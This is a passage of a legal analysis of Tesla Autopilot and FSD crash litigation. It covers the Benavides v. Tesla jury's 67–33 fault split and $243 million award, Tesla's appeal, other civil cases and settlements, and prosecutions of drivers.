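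Chhabria found the name "Autopilot" "plausibly misleading", especially given the allegations that Tesla employees had worried about it and that German regulators had asked for a change. He also held that Musk's predictions could support a fraud claim, although predictions usually can't. People may reasonably rely on predictions from someone with special knowledge, and Musk ran the company. It didn't matter that Mendoza's car was older than the 2016 statements, because Tesla could improve its cars with software updates.

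However, the name was the only statement that Mendoza had relied on, according to the family's complaint. California law can excuse plaintiffs from identifying the particular advertisements they relied on if those were part of a long campaign with one deceptive message. Chhabria doubted that this applied to six years of varied statements about a fast-changing technology. For example, Musk claimed in 2016 that Autopilot was probably better than a human, and that could be false even if his 2020 claim about Tesla's safety statistics was true. To use any statement other than the name at trial, the family would need evidence that Mendoza had relied on it.

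Chhabria dismissed a separate claim that Tesla had concealed Autopilot's limits but let the family try again. Tesla later settled, so no jury decided whether the name had misled Mendoza.

### Tesla's defence of the name

Tesla has long compared Autopilot to the autopilot in an aircraft, which handles much of the flying but still needs a pilot. This is accurate about aircraft, but airline pilots have extensive training, and at cruising altitude they often have much longer to deal with a problem than a driver approaching a stopped truck. Most car buyers have never used an aircraft autopilot and are more likely to know the word from everyday speech, in which doing something on autopilot means doing it without thinking.

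Tesla's warnings are a better defence. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* reports that, in the Mendoza case, the company said the driver had ignored both the manual and active warnings in the car. A driver who has dismissed dozens of reminders can't credibly say that Tesla never asked for attention. But drivers can't learn from a reminder to hold the wheel that the car may fail to brake for a stationary vehicle. The Key Largo driver could have obeyed every reminder and still believed, as he testified, that Autopilot would stop for a parked car. More specific warnings don't always work either. In the 2018 test-track study by Victor and colleagues, some of the drivers who crashed despite watching the road had been explicitly told about the system's limitations.

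### Can Tesla blame drivers for relying on Autopilot?

If a company encourages people to rely on its product, it is in a poor position to blame them when they do. This limits how much Tesla can fairly blame drivers, but it doesn't make them innocent. A pedestrian hit by a Tesla can still blame the driver for looking at a phone, whatever Tesla's advertisements said.

The driver's reliance on Autopilot also has to resemble what Tesla encouraged. The name might explain why someone let go of the wheel on an empty highway, but it is a poor excuse for driving drunk or well over the speed limit.

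Showing that marketing contributed to a particular crash requires evidence that the driver encountered a claim, believed it, and supervised the car less as a result. The Culver City driver knew that his car did not fully drive itself and thought Autopilot was reliable, but he may have formed that opinion of Autopilot from using the car rather than from Tesla's advertising. Old messages, conversations with family and changes in how a driver used the car could all help establish the connection. A driver's own account after a crash is less reliable, because blaming Tesla may reduce the driver's liability.

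The IIHS survey can't fill this gap. Suppose a driver believed that it was safe to let go of the wheel with Autopilot on. If the name never made anyone more cautious, the share of such people who would have answered differently about the next most misleading name is

$$\frac{48 - 33}{48} \approx 31\%.$$

So even if drivers who crash were like the people in the survey, the name would probably not have made the difference for any particular driver. A civil plaintiff usually has to show that the alleged cause more likely than not led to the harm.

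The same need for individual evidence has blocked a class action by FSD buyers. In October 2026 the Ninth Circuit threw out an order that had let thousands of Californians sue Tesla together over its claim that their cars had the hardware for full self-driving. According to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026), the judges said the plaintiffs could not show that every buyer had been exposed to the claim. The judges did not decide whether the claim was false.

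Tesla can be at fault for its marketing even if nobody can trace a crash to it. If the name Autopilot makes many more people think they can let go of the wheel, Tesla has wrongly put them and others at risk, even if most of them never crash. This is a reason to criticize Tesla for creating a danger, but it isn't enough to hold the company responsible for a particular death.

The complaint about where Autopilot could be used is easier to prove than the complaint about its name, because it doesn't depend on what the driver believed. If Tesla had blocked Autosteer on US-27A, the Williston driver would have had to steer, whatever he thought "Autopilot" meant.

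## How a Florida jury divided the blame in Benavides v. Tesla

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami had to decide how much of a fatal crash was the driver's fault and how much was Tesla's. The driver, George McGee, had admitted within minutes that he wasn't watching the road. The man he injured and the family of the woman he killed argued that Tesla shared the blame because its design had encouraged him to look away.

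### The crash on Card Sound Road

McGee bought a 2019 Model S early that year, hoping it would help with the 100-mile drive he made two or three times a week between Boca Raton and Key Largo. On the night of 25 April 2019 he was a few miles from home on Card Sound Road, a two-lane road with little lighting where people often walk or park at the roadside. Autopilot was on, and he was pressing the accelerator to go 62 mph when he dropped his phone and reached down for it.

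The road ended at a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light. The Tesla went straight through and hit the side of a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly hurt Dillon Angulo. The car had detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it sounded no alarm and did not brake. Judge Beth Bloom of the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida set out these facts in her June 2025 ruling on which claims could go to trial.

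McGee told the 911 operator "I dropped my phone" and said he had been looking down. He later accepted that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash.

### Twenty-three strikeouts

In the three months that McGee owned the car, it gave him 23 strikeouts, about one per commute, and warned him about inattention roughly every ten miles. He could get around each shut-off by pulling over and shifting into Park, then back into Drive. On average, he had Autopilot running again two and a half minutes after a strikeout. He used it for 84% to 91% of his driving time.

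On the last trip, the driver had already had one strikeout and five audible warnings, and one more chime would have brought another strikeout. Tesla had recorded this behaviour for months but had not trained him or significantly restricted his use of Autopilot.

The plaintiffs could use this history to argue that Tesla had ample evidence of misuse and a penalty that barely inconvenienced the driver, while Tesla could use it to argue that he ignored every warning he got. The history can't show that Autopilot made him less attentive, because a Tesla gives strikeouts only while Autopilot is on, so there is no similar record of how he behaved when he was steering for himself.

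### What McGee expected the car to do

McGee testified that driving safely was his job even with Autopilot on. He knew that the car was not self-driving and that he had to respond to stop signs and red lights himself. But he also thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes and stop for a parked car.

Tesla treated the first part of McGee's testimony as a confession, while the plaintiffs treated the second part as proof that he was confused. Bloom thought a juror could reasonably believe both. She compared McGee to a ship's captain who is responsible for the voyage but trusts the first mate to step in.

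This comparison explains why McGee might have felt safe looking away, but it excuses only part of what he did. He had braked at the junction dozens of times, so he knew the car would not stop there by itself. Reaching for a phone as he approached it would have been reckless even if Autopilot had been as capable as he believed. He also gave his account after the crash, when he had an obvious reason to share the blame.

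There is no evidence that he had heard Elon Musk's claims about Autopilot, and he did not think they had influenced his purchase. He had probably watched videos online, including one of Tesla drivers with their hands off the wheel. He never read the owner's manual.

### The case against the design

Florida law gives plaintiffs two ways to prove that a design is defective. They can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it as intended or in a way the maker could have foreseen. They can also show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger, and that not using it made the product unreasonably unsafe. The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot was defective because it could be used on unsuitable roads, monitored drivers poorly, and neither warned McGee nor braked.

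The plaintiffs' main witnesses were Mary Cummings, an expert on the safety of autonomous systems, and Alan Moore, an engineer who reconstructs crashes. Cummings wrote that Tesla expected Autopilot to work on roads like this one but had labelled barriers for the car's vision system only on or near highways. She thought this left the car effectively blind to some obstacles elsewhere. She also thought McGee had become complacent, and summed up his attitude as "My car's got it".

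On monitoring, Tesla replied that a quicker hands-off alert would have made no difference, because the steering wheel sensor had detected McGee's hands throughout the last 20 seconds. The plaintiffs clearly had the stronger argument. They answered that this was their complaint, since a man groping on the floor for a phone had passed Tesla's attention test for 20 seconds.

The braking claim was harder to prove. Moore believed that if the car had reacted when it detected the obstacles, it or McGee could have avoided the crash or made it much less severe. The car registered the stop sign from about 61 metres away. Tesla's reconstruction puts the Tahoe roughly 42 metres past the sign, so the car would have been about 103 metres from the Tahoe, or 3.7 seconds at 62 mph. Hard automatic braking from that speed takes about 55 metres, so it would have stopped the car in time. A chime would have left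 very little margin even for a driver with quick reactions, and McGee would first have had to sit up and work out what was happening.

Tesla (2025) gave a strong answer in its August 2025 motion to overturn the verdict. It explained that the car had detected these objects in "shadow mode", software that collects data for developing future features and cannot brake or steer. In 2019 the industry designed emergency braking to respond to the rear of a vehicle in the same lane, partly to limit false alarms. Tesla's expert, Ryan Harrington, had tested a Mercedes, a Subaru and a Volvo from the same model year, and Tesla said none of the top-rated cars it tested could have avoided the collision. The plaintiffs objected that Harrington had left those cars' driver-assistance features off. Tesla considered this a fair comparison because its own car's driver was overriding cruise control with the accelerator.

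### Would McGee have crashed anyway?

Tesla's main defence was that McGee was the sole cause of the crash. The plaintiffs' own experts had conceded points that supported this defence. Moore agreed that people use phones in cars without Autopilot, that other drivers run the stop sign on Card Sound Road, and that McGee could have done the same without Autopilot. Blocking Autopilot on that road would not have stopped him from speeding. Cummings agreed that it would be "speculative" to say McGee would have left his phone alone in an ordinary car, and she had no study showing that the name Autopilot confused drivers. Both sides agreed that in the last five seconds McGee was better placed than Tesla to prevent the crash.

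These concessions are less damaging than they sound. The plaintiffs had to show that a defect was more likely than not a substantial cause of the crash, but they didn't have to rule out every other way it could have happened. A driver steering on a dark road also has a strong reason not to bend down for several seconds, because the car would soon leave its lane.

The experts were on weaker ground when they claimed that a longer suspension would have prevented the crash. Cummings thought that under the 2023 recall rules McGee would "probably" have been suspended that day. He had a strikeout about every four days. If he had carried on in the same way under a rule that suspends drivers for a week after three strikeouts, he would have spent about 12 days using Autopilot for every 7 days without it. The chance of being suspended on any given day would then be

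$$\frac{7}{12 + 7} \approx 37\%,$$

which is less than even. Moore also considered a suspension of a week for every strikeout. That would have helped much more, since McGee had already had a strikeout on the final trip.

Moore also argued that McGee was so keen to keep Autopilot running that he would have behaved better if he had risked losing it for a week. This seems plausible, though Moore's evidence was undocumented conversations with Tesla owners. Tesla countered that McGee was reckless, not complacent, and that no safeguard would have changed his behavior. But a penalty of two and a half minutes was a poor test of whether a much longer one would have worked.

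Tesla concentrated on the last few seconds, when McGee had his foot on the accelerator and a hand on the wheel and no car of the time would have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs' best points concerned the preceding three months and the decision to let Autopilot run on that road. Tesla's argument that no car should stop while its driver is pressing the accelerator is a good answer to the braking claim, but it barely addresses the plaintiffs' other two points.

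### What the June 2025 ruling let through

Bloom allowed the design-defect and failure-to-warn claims to go to trial. She held that a crash can have several legal causes, so McGee's admitted negligence did not automatically clear Tesla. Tesla's adherence to industry practice did not settle the matter either, because in Florida it is evidence, but not proof, that a design is sound.

Bloom excluded some of the testimony from the plaintiffs' experts. She barred Moore from telling the jury that Tesla had trained McGee inadequately or that beta software was risky, because he had not explained the basis for either opinion. She let Cummings testify about training because Cummings had support for her view, including an admission by Tesla's experts that drivers mostly learn Autopilot by trial and error. She also excluded Harrington's tests in which cars approached the back of a target in daylight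 at 25 mph, because they were too unlike the crash, but she allowed the night tests at around 60 mph.

The manual contained warnings that appeared clear, including one that cruise control might not brake for stationary vehicles, especially above 50 mph. In Florida, a claim that a warning was inadequate usually fails if the person it was meant for never read it. The failure-to-warn claim survived on a narrow point because the plaintiffs argued that Tesla had made the manual hard to find by putting it on the touchscreen, and Bloom left that to the jury. She also found that the messages on the car's display were closer to instructions than warnings, because they told drivers what to do without mentioning injury or death.

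This was probably the plaintiffs' weakest claim. Tesla pointed out that McGee had not read the paper manuals for his other cars either, and said he had received one audible and four visual warnings in the last 75 seconds before the crash. But the two sides had agreed before trial that he got no alerts between a message 66 seconds before impact and the one that accompanied Autopilot's abort, so most of the warnings Tesla counted must have come more than a minute before the crash.

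Bloom dismissed two other claims. She rejected the claim of a manufacturing defect because the plaintiffs had no evidence that McGee's car differed from Tesla's intended design. She also rejected a claim of negligent misrepresentation, because Benavides Leon and Angulo had not themselves relied on anything Tesla said. That rule is harsh on bystanders. If a company misleads a driver about what a car can do, the person the driver hits may suffer most from the false statement but cannot sue over it. The plaintiffs could still sue over the product itself.

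Bloom allowed the plaintiffs to seek punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. In Florida these require clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. In cases about car design, the standard is a reckless disregard for life equivalent to manslaughter. She thought a jury could find that Tesla's conduct met that standard, because the NTSB had asked the company in 2017 to restrict systems like Autopilot to suitable roads, and Tesla had the technology to do so but did not.

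### The dispute over crash data

The plaintiffs accused Tesla of withholding Autopilot data from the Florida Highway Patrol after the crash. According to Tesla, the plaintiffs called three witnesses solely to testify about how the company handled the data, and told the jury that this handling showed "consciousness of guilt". Tesla maintained that nobody had deleted or corrupted the relevant data, and that the plaintiffs' own experts had confirmed this and used the data extensively.

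Before the trial, Bloom rejected the argument that Tesla withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith. After the jury had heard evidence about this allegation, she ruled that it had no bearing on punitive damages but let the plaintiffs' lawyers use it in their closing argument on liability. Tesla says this was unfair and is grounds for a new trial. Cummings gave Tesla's argument some support when she told a reporter that she thought the jury had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up.

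Tesla is right that nothing a company does with data after a crash can make the car's design defective. The argument that the jury punished it for the wrong thing is therefore serious, although Cummings was not on the jury and could only guess at its reasons. But the plaintiffs had good reason to care about the data. Without the car's logs, nobody could have known about the 23 strikeouts or what the car had detected, and a family depends heavily on the manufacturer for such records.

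### The verdict

The jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It valued Angulo's losses at $70 million. Tesla's share of the damages for Benavides Leon's death was $19.5 million, which implies a total of about $59 million for her family.

| | Total damages | McGee's 67% | Tesla's 33% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death of Benavides Leon | $59 million | $39.5 million | $19.5 million |
| Injuries to Angulo | $70 million | $46.9 million | $23.1 million |
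| Both | $129 million | $86.4 million | $42.6 million |

The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, for a total of

$$19.5 + 23.1 + 200 = 242.6 \text{ million dollars},$$

which news reports usually round to $243 million. More than four fifths of that sum is punishment.

Tesla was assigned a third of the fault but had to pay almost all the damages because McGee was not a defendant at this trial. The jury had to estimate his share of the fault to work out Tesla's, but it could not punish him or make him pay. The size of the punitive award therefore doesn't mean that the jurors thought Tesla had behaved worse than McGee.

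### What the 67–33 split establishes

The jury found that Tesla's design or warnings were a substantial cause of the crash, even though the driver had confessed, had been speeding and had ignored warnings for months. The verdict shows that a driver's obvious negligence doesn't necessarily protect the manufacturer in other cases. It doesn't bind other juries, which may see different evidence about different drivers.

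The 33% figure is the jury's judgment of Tesla's share of the blame. It isn't based on a measurement, and it isn't the probability that Autopilot caused the crash. Another jury could have heard the same witnesses and settled on 20% or 50%. Jurors don't have to explain how they reach such a number, and this one covers the road limit, the monitoring, the braking and the warnings together, so an engineer could not learn from the verdict which of these to fix.

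The split also doesn't show how to divide blame in a typical Autopilot crash. Probably few drivers have collected strikeouts as fast as McGee did. A driver who had kept both hands on the wheel but stopped concentrating would have been a far more sympathetic witness, and a jury might well have assigned Tesla a larger share. But Tesla's records gave the company an unusually clear warning about McGee, which it would not have had about a driver with no strikeouts.

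### Tesla's appeal

In February 2026, Bloom rejected Tesla's motion to overturn the verdict, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). The case then went to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The court does not appear to have ruled as of early December 2026.

Tesla's main argument on liability in its August motion was that the car was as good as any on sale. Florida requires juries to consider the state of the art when the product was made. Tesla counted more than 70 models with driver assistance in 2019 and said that only the Cadillac CT6 limited where drivers could use the system and only four models monitored drivers with a camera. The Cadillac's system was also hands-free, which Tesla considered a different kind of product. Tesla argued that if Autopilot was defective, almost every comparable system on the market was too.

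The plaintiffs had answered this before the trial. The Cadillac proved that a road limit was feasible, and Tesla's car could already tell what kind of road it was on. They expected "a far less deadly" car from Tesla, not a perfect one. A design can also be unsafe even if most of the industry sells it. The NTSB had sent its 2017 recommendation to six manufacturers, so it evidently did not consider common practice good enough.

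Besides the crash data, Tesla objects that the jury heard too much about Musk's statements, many of which were about future cars, and about other Autopilot crashes. Bloom had told jurors to treat those crashes only as evidence of what Tesla knew, and not to infer that a defect had caused them. Tesla also argues that the appeals court must order a new trial if even one of the plaintiffs' theories lacked support, because nobody can tell which theory the jury accepted. If the court agrees, the weak failure-to-warn claim could be enough to overturn the whole verdict.

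Tesla has a better chance of reducing the punitive damages. In February 2025 a Florida appeals court refused to allow them in *Tesla v. Banner*, another Autopilot case, because it found that the system was state of the art and met industry and regulatory standards. Tesla argues that federal judges applying Florida law must follow that decision. Before the trial, Bloom had ruled that *Banner* was different because it was at an earlier stage and the court had seen no comparable evidence that Tesla knew of the danger and could have fixed it. Tesla replies that the plaintiffs could no longer rely on much of this evidence after Bloom ruled at trial that neither the data dispute nor Musk's statements could support punitive damages.

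Even if some punitive damages are justified, Florida generally limits them to three times the compensatory damages. The parties disagree over whether to count the full $129 million in compensatory damages or only Tesla's share. Three times the full amount is $387 million, far above the jury's punitive award, while three times Tesla's share is about $128 million, well below it. Tesla also argues that the US Constitution limits punitive damages to no more than its share of the compensation. The main possible outcomes below leave aside Tesla's separate request to cut that share to about $23 million.

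| Outcome of the appeal | Compensation | Punitive damages | Tesla pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict stands | $42.6 million | $200 million | $242.6 million |
| Limit of three times Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $127.8 million | $170.4 million |
| Limit equal to Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $42.6 million | $85.2 million |
| No punitive damages | $42.6 million | None | $42.6 million |
| Tesla not liable | None | None | Nothing |

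The jury's finding that Tesla was 33% at fault would stand in the middle three outcomes, so a headline that Tesla had won its appeal might mean only that the company had to pay less.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed a brief supporting Tesla on 9 July 2026, and the attorneys general of Alabama and Georgia joined it. 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026) reports that they want the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. They argue that excessive punishment discourages innovations that benefit society. Tesla makes the same argument and adds that manufacturers will abandon safety features if a few drivers' recklessness can lead to lawsuits over them.

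This worry is reasonable for the braking claim, where the plaintiffs faulted Tesla for lacking something that no other manufacturer had. It is much less convincing for the road limit. Tesla could have kept Autopilot off Card Sound Road without inventing anything, and a company that expects to pay damages for leaving out such a limit has a reason to add one.

About three weeks before Uthmeier filed the brief, his fundraising committee accepted $25,000 from a political committee linked to the Southern Group, one of the firms that lobby for Tesla in Florida. Jason Garcia, the journalist who first reported the timing, cautioned that the firm has many clients and that nobody can tie the donation to Tesla. The donation does not affect whether the three states are right about the cap.

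### Florida's proposed limits on liability

Florida's legislature has considered changing the rules for future cases. Senator Tom Leek's Senate Bill 1616 would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driver-assistance systems and allowed punitive damages against them only in specified circumstances. The bill stalled in the Judiciary Committee on 13 March 2026, 快科技 reports. Legislators can reintroduce it in the next session, and Leek is in line to become president of the Senate after the 2030 elections.

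With clearer rules, manufacturers could predict what a crash might cost them, and awards for similar injuries might vary less from jury to jury. But if the rules limited what the manufacturer pays, the victims of a crash like this one would have to recover more from the driver, who may have nothing close to $86 million, or bear the loss themselves.

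## How other lawsuits and prosecutions treated drivers and Tesla

Tesla won both Autopilot crash lawsuits that California juries decided before the Benavides verdict. Since then, it has settled several cases, some shortly before trial. In six other civil cases, the outcome depended heavily on the question the court had to answer.

| Case | What allegedly went wrong | The driver's conduct | Outcome |
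|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu | Autopilot swerved into a curb, and the airbag injured the driver | Used Autopilot on city streets; jurors thought she was distracted | Jury found for Tesla, April 2023 |
| Molander | A steering fault sent the car off a highway | Had drunk alcohol | Jury found for Tesla, October 2023 |
| Banner | The car did not brake for a crossing truck | Was going 14 mph over the limit; no detected input for eight seconds | Appeals court barred punitive damages, February 2025 |
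| Huang | Autopilot steered towards a barrier, and Tesla had exaggerated its abilities | Was apparently playing a phone game | Settled, April 2024 |
| Story | A car on FSD hit a pedestrian in sun glare | Was travelling at high speed | Settled, June 2026 |
| Mendoza | Tesla misrepresented Autopilot, which hit a fire truck | Ignored warnings, according to Tesla | Settled, September 2026 |

### The two California verdicts

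Justine Hsu's Model S swerved into a curb in Los Angeles in 2019 while Autopilot was on. She said the airbag fractured her jaw and knocked out teeth. She sued Tesla for more than $3 million over the design of both Autopilot and the airbag. The jury awarded her nothing and found that Tesla had not intentionally failed to disclose facts, according to KSL's *Tesla wins bellwether trial over Autopilot car crash*.

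Jurors told Roy, Levine and Jin (2023, *Exclusive-Tesla's Autopilot never claimed to be self-pilot*) that they thought Tesla had clearly warned that the car did not drive itself, and that they blamed Hsu's distraction. One juror, Mitchell Vasseur, called her inattention a mistake that anyone could make. That is a good reason both to sympathize with Hsu and to expect a manufacturer to plan for the mistake. Her lawyer, Donald Slavik, pointed out that the car's alert to put her hands on the wheel came less than a second before the car hit the curb.

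Hsu could have recovered damages despite her distraction. California's pure comparative fault rule divides responsibility by percentage, so a driver who is 90% to blame can still recover 10% of her losses from the maker of a defective product. She got nothing because the jury found that Autopilot had not failed to perform safely. In their explanations, the jurors mixed her conduct with the car's safety, although Tesla's warnings were relevant to both, since a clear warning changes what an ordinary buyer should expect of a car.

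The Molander case concerned a 2019 crash in which Micah Lee's Model 3 left a highway east of Los Angeles at 65 mph, hit a palm tree and caught fire. The crash killed Lee and seriously injured his two passengers, one of them an eight-year-old boy. The plaintiffs asked for $400 million plus punitive damages. Tesla replied that Lee had been drinking and that nobody could be sure Autopilot was on.

The jury had to decide only whether a manufacturing defect had affected the steering, Carrier Management (2023) reported. It did not consider whether Autopilot's design encouraged drivers to misuse it, which is the question most Autopilot lawsuits raise. Matthew Wansley, a law professor and former lawyer for a self-driving startup, said he would have found this confusing as a juror. The plaintiffs had an internal Tesla analysis from 2017 that listed an "incorrect steering command" as a defect, but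 Tesla's lawyer said the document covered problems that could arise in theory.

The jurors voted 9–3 to clear Tesla on the fourth day of deliberations. A civil verdict in California requires at least nine of twelve votes, so one more dissent would have prevented a verdict. Marquette University Law School later wrote that the jury "had no trouble" clearing Tesla, which is hard to reconcile with the vote.

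Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, thought both verdicts showed that jurors still saw "a human in the driver's seat being where the buck stops." His explanation fits Hsu better than Molander, because the Molander jury could have rejected the steering claim without forming a view about the driver's duties.

### Whether it matters who sues

A driver who sues Tesla can face an obstacle that a bystander doesn't, because most states bar claims by plaintiffs who bear most of the blame. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) explains that in those states, a driver who was 67% at fault, like the one in *Benavides*, would recover nothing from Tesla.

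| Who sues | What Tesla owes |
|---|---|
| A bystander who did nothing wrong | $3.3 million |
| The driver, in a state like California | $3.3 million |
| The driver, in most states | Nothing |

The table assumes that Tesla pays only its own share. Even if the driver is equally careless and the design equally bad in all three rows, Tesla can owe nothing because of who was hurt. One argument for the bar is that it seems odd to pay people for harm they mostly caused themselves. But it also means that manufacturers pay least for the crashes that kill their own customers, which make up most of the fatal Autopilot crashes, according to the same article.

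The injured passengers in the Molander case lost even though they, like the bystanders in the Florida case, had not been driving. The victims' status as bystanders is therefore not enough to explain why Tesla lost in Florida.

### Why the Banner family could not seek punitive damages

The family of Jeremy Banner, the driver who died in the Delray Beach crash, filed a lawsuit that raised much the same complaints as *Benavides* about where Autopilot could be used and how it checked drivers' attention. The trial judge thought these complaints were enough for the family to seek punitive damages. He thought at least some ordinary consumers must have believed the cars could drive themselves hands-free, according to CarComplaints' *Tesla Autopilot Crash Lawsuit Continues in Death of Jeremy Banner*.

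Three judges of Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal reversed that decision in *Tesla, Inc., A/K/A Tesla Florida, Inc. v. Kim Banner* (2025). They applied the same manslaughter standard that Bloom later used in *Benavides*. They saw no evidence that Tesla knew or should have known that its system, which came with repeated warnings, was likely to cause death or great bodily injury.

Tesla had a stronger argument about warnings in the Banner case than in many others. To turn on Autosteer for the first time, Banner had to accept a message saying that it was designed for highways with a centre divider and "no cross-traffic". He was also a software engineer who had declined to buy the Full Self-Driving option, so he was a poor example of a customer who thought he had bought a self-driving car.

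The judges were less persuasive when they wrote that Tesla could not be liable for failing to provide technology that "did not exist". This fairly answers the complaint about braking for crossing trucks, since NHTSA's 2017 survey of car makers had found no system designed to brake for them. But General Motors already limited the roads where its system worked and used a camera to monitor the driver. The ruling left the family free to pursue compensation.

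### The cases Tesla settled

The family of Walter Huang, who died in the Mountain View crash, sued Tesla in 2019. They claimed that the company had promoted Autopilot in ways that made owners think they didn't need to stay vigilant. Tesla settled the day before the trial was due to begin, according to the Associated Press' *Tesla settles wrongful death lawsuit brought by family of Apple engineer* (2024). The family had also sued the State of California, so a jury might have had to divide the blame among Huang for his phone game, Tesla for the car's steering and the state for not repairing the crash cushion.

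In the Arizona case, a Model Y on FSD hit Johna Story, 71, at high speed after she got out of her car to help direct traffic around vehicles that had crashed in blinding sun glare. Hers was the first known pedestrian death linked to Tesla's automation, and it prompted NHTSA's investigation of FSD in poor visibility. Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026) reports that her daughter sued both Tesla and the driver. A trial could have examined how much blame a driver bears when glare may affect both the driver's eyes and the car's cameras.

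Genesis Mendoza Martinez had been using Autopilot for about 12 minutes when his Model S hit a fire truck parked across a California freeway around 4 a.m. His brother, a passenger, was badly hurt. Tesla settled the family's fraud claim over the name "Autopilot" on undisclosed terms before it reached a jury, according to Electrek's *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*.

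Tesla also settled two lawsuits within weeks of the Florida verdict, each about a month before trial. One concerned the Gardena crash, and the other a 15-year-old boy who died when a Model 3 on Autopilot rear-ended his father's vehicle in Alameda County. FreightWaves' *Tesla settles two California Autopilot suits after recent Florida loss* reports that, according to the second lawsuit, the Tesla's driver saw the other vehicle moving into his lane and tried to take over but couldn't avoid the collision. If that account is right, the case differs from the usual one, in which the driver never reacted.

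### What the public loses when a case settles

When Tesla (2024) asked a court to seal the amount of its settlement with the Huang family, it argued that other claimants might treat the figure as evidence of its potential liability, which would make later cases harder to settle. Tesla said it would not have settled without a promise of confidentiality. It also argued that publicity could expose the family, including two children, to identity theft and to people seeking their money.

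The family had agreed to the secrecy, and plaintiffs often have good reasons to settle. Hsu's lawsuit, for example, took about three years and got her nothing. A bereaved family has only one case, so it can't make up for losing it by winning another.

Tesla also has financial reasons that imply no guilt. It turned down an offer to settle *Benavides* for $60 million, as Reuters' *Tesla settles two 2019 California autopilot crash lawsuits* (2025) reports, and the jury then awarded about $242.6 million. Leaving aside legal fees and any reduction on appeal, refusing the offer made financial sense only if Tesla thought the chance of such a verdict was below

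$$\frac{60}{242.6} \approx 25\%.$$

A company that expects to win 70% of the time should accept an offer like that, so Electrek reads too much into Tesla's settlements when it calls them "an admission".

Still, the public loses information when a case settles, because engineers usually don't have to explain their decisions in open court. During the Molander trial, people outside Tesla learned about the 2017 steering analysis. They also learned that the company had since developed a system to stop Autopilot from making the turn that caused the crash.

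How much this matters depends on what is already public. The NTSB had published a detailed reconstruction of Huang's crash four years before the settlement, and Bloomberg obtained video and photographs of Story's through public-records requests. Without a federal report, outsiders may have little besides the manufacturer's own reports to regulators. Electrek found that Tesla had redacted the description of the crash in 99.9% of its filings, while GM, Ford and Toyota redacted almost none. Lambert reports that Tesla's data on the October 2026 Route 55 case also contains redactions, so the public knows that driver assistance was engaged but little about what the car did.

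In the Huang case, Tesla stressed that it wanted to hide only "a single number", the settlement amount. Courts could hold companies to that by letting them seal the amount, which is of little use to anyone trying to make cars safer, but not the alert log or the design documents. Those records could be very useful for safety, and Tesla's argument about family privacy doesn't require hiding them.

### The prosecution of Kevin Aziz Riad

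Kevin Aziz Riad, a limousine service driver, was at the wheel of a Model S in Gardena in December 2019 when it left a freeway on Autopilot, ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic. Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez died at the scene.

Los Angeles County prosecutors charged Aziz Riad with two counts of vehicular manslaughter in October 2021. Krisher and Dazio (2022) reported that he appeared to be the first person in the United States to face a felony charge over a fatal crash while using partial automation. He first pleaded not guilty, then no contest to both counts of vehicular manslaughter with gross negligence. He could have gone to prison for more than seven years, but in June 2023 a judge gave him two years of probation, according to Autobody News' *Tesla Driver in Fatal Model S Crash in CA Gets Probation*. The Truth About Cars' *Tesla Driver Receives Felony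 For Fatal Autopilot Collision* lists further terms, including 90 days of house arrest and 100 hours of community service.

Aziz Riad also had to pay the families just over $23,000. Slavik, who represented Alcazar Lopez's family as well as Hsu, called this "a very small amount of the damages" in Fortune's *Tesla driver who killed 2 people while using autopilot must pay $23,000* (2023). Lorena Ochoa, Alcazar Lopez's wife, thought both the driver and Tesla deserved harsher treatment. "They make cars that they know cause accidents, and they don't care," she told a reporter, in an article republished by Carrier Management (2023). The sentence was lenient for two deaths, but nobody suggested that Aziz Riad had meant to hurt anyone. When Tesla settled the families' civil lawsuits in 2025, the trial against him was still due to go ahead.

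The best-known later prosecution is of Michael Butler, the driver in the Katy crash. A judge set bail at $150,000 and ordered him not to drive, Reuters reported. Manslaughter in Texas requires recklessness, so prosecutors have to show that he knew of a serious risk and disregarded it. That would be difficult if he passed out without warning and much easier if he floored the accelerator on purpose. Either way, the case may offer little guidance on supervising FSD, because he had overridden it.

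Rafaela Vasquez's case is a useful comparison because she was paid to supervise a self-driving car. She was the safety driver in an Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of probation. A paid supervisor has a clearer duty to watch than a customer who bought the system for convenience. But Uber had designed the task and put her alone in the car, and prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging the company.

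### Why prosecutors charge drivers

Criminal negligence is easier to prove against a driver than against a carmaker because one person did something dangerous at a known time and place. A prosecutor can show jurors the red light, the speed and the unused brake. At a carmaker, one team may choose the sensor, another may write the alerts and an executive may approve the release, so it can be hard to find anyone who knew enough to be reckless. The company can also argue that it warned the driver and that the driver broke the law.

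American prosecutors can charge a company with homicide, but they rarely do. In the best-known case against a carmaker, an Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide in 1980 over three deaths in a burning Pinto. The US Justice Department has investigated Tesla over its claims about what its cars could do, not over a particular death.

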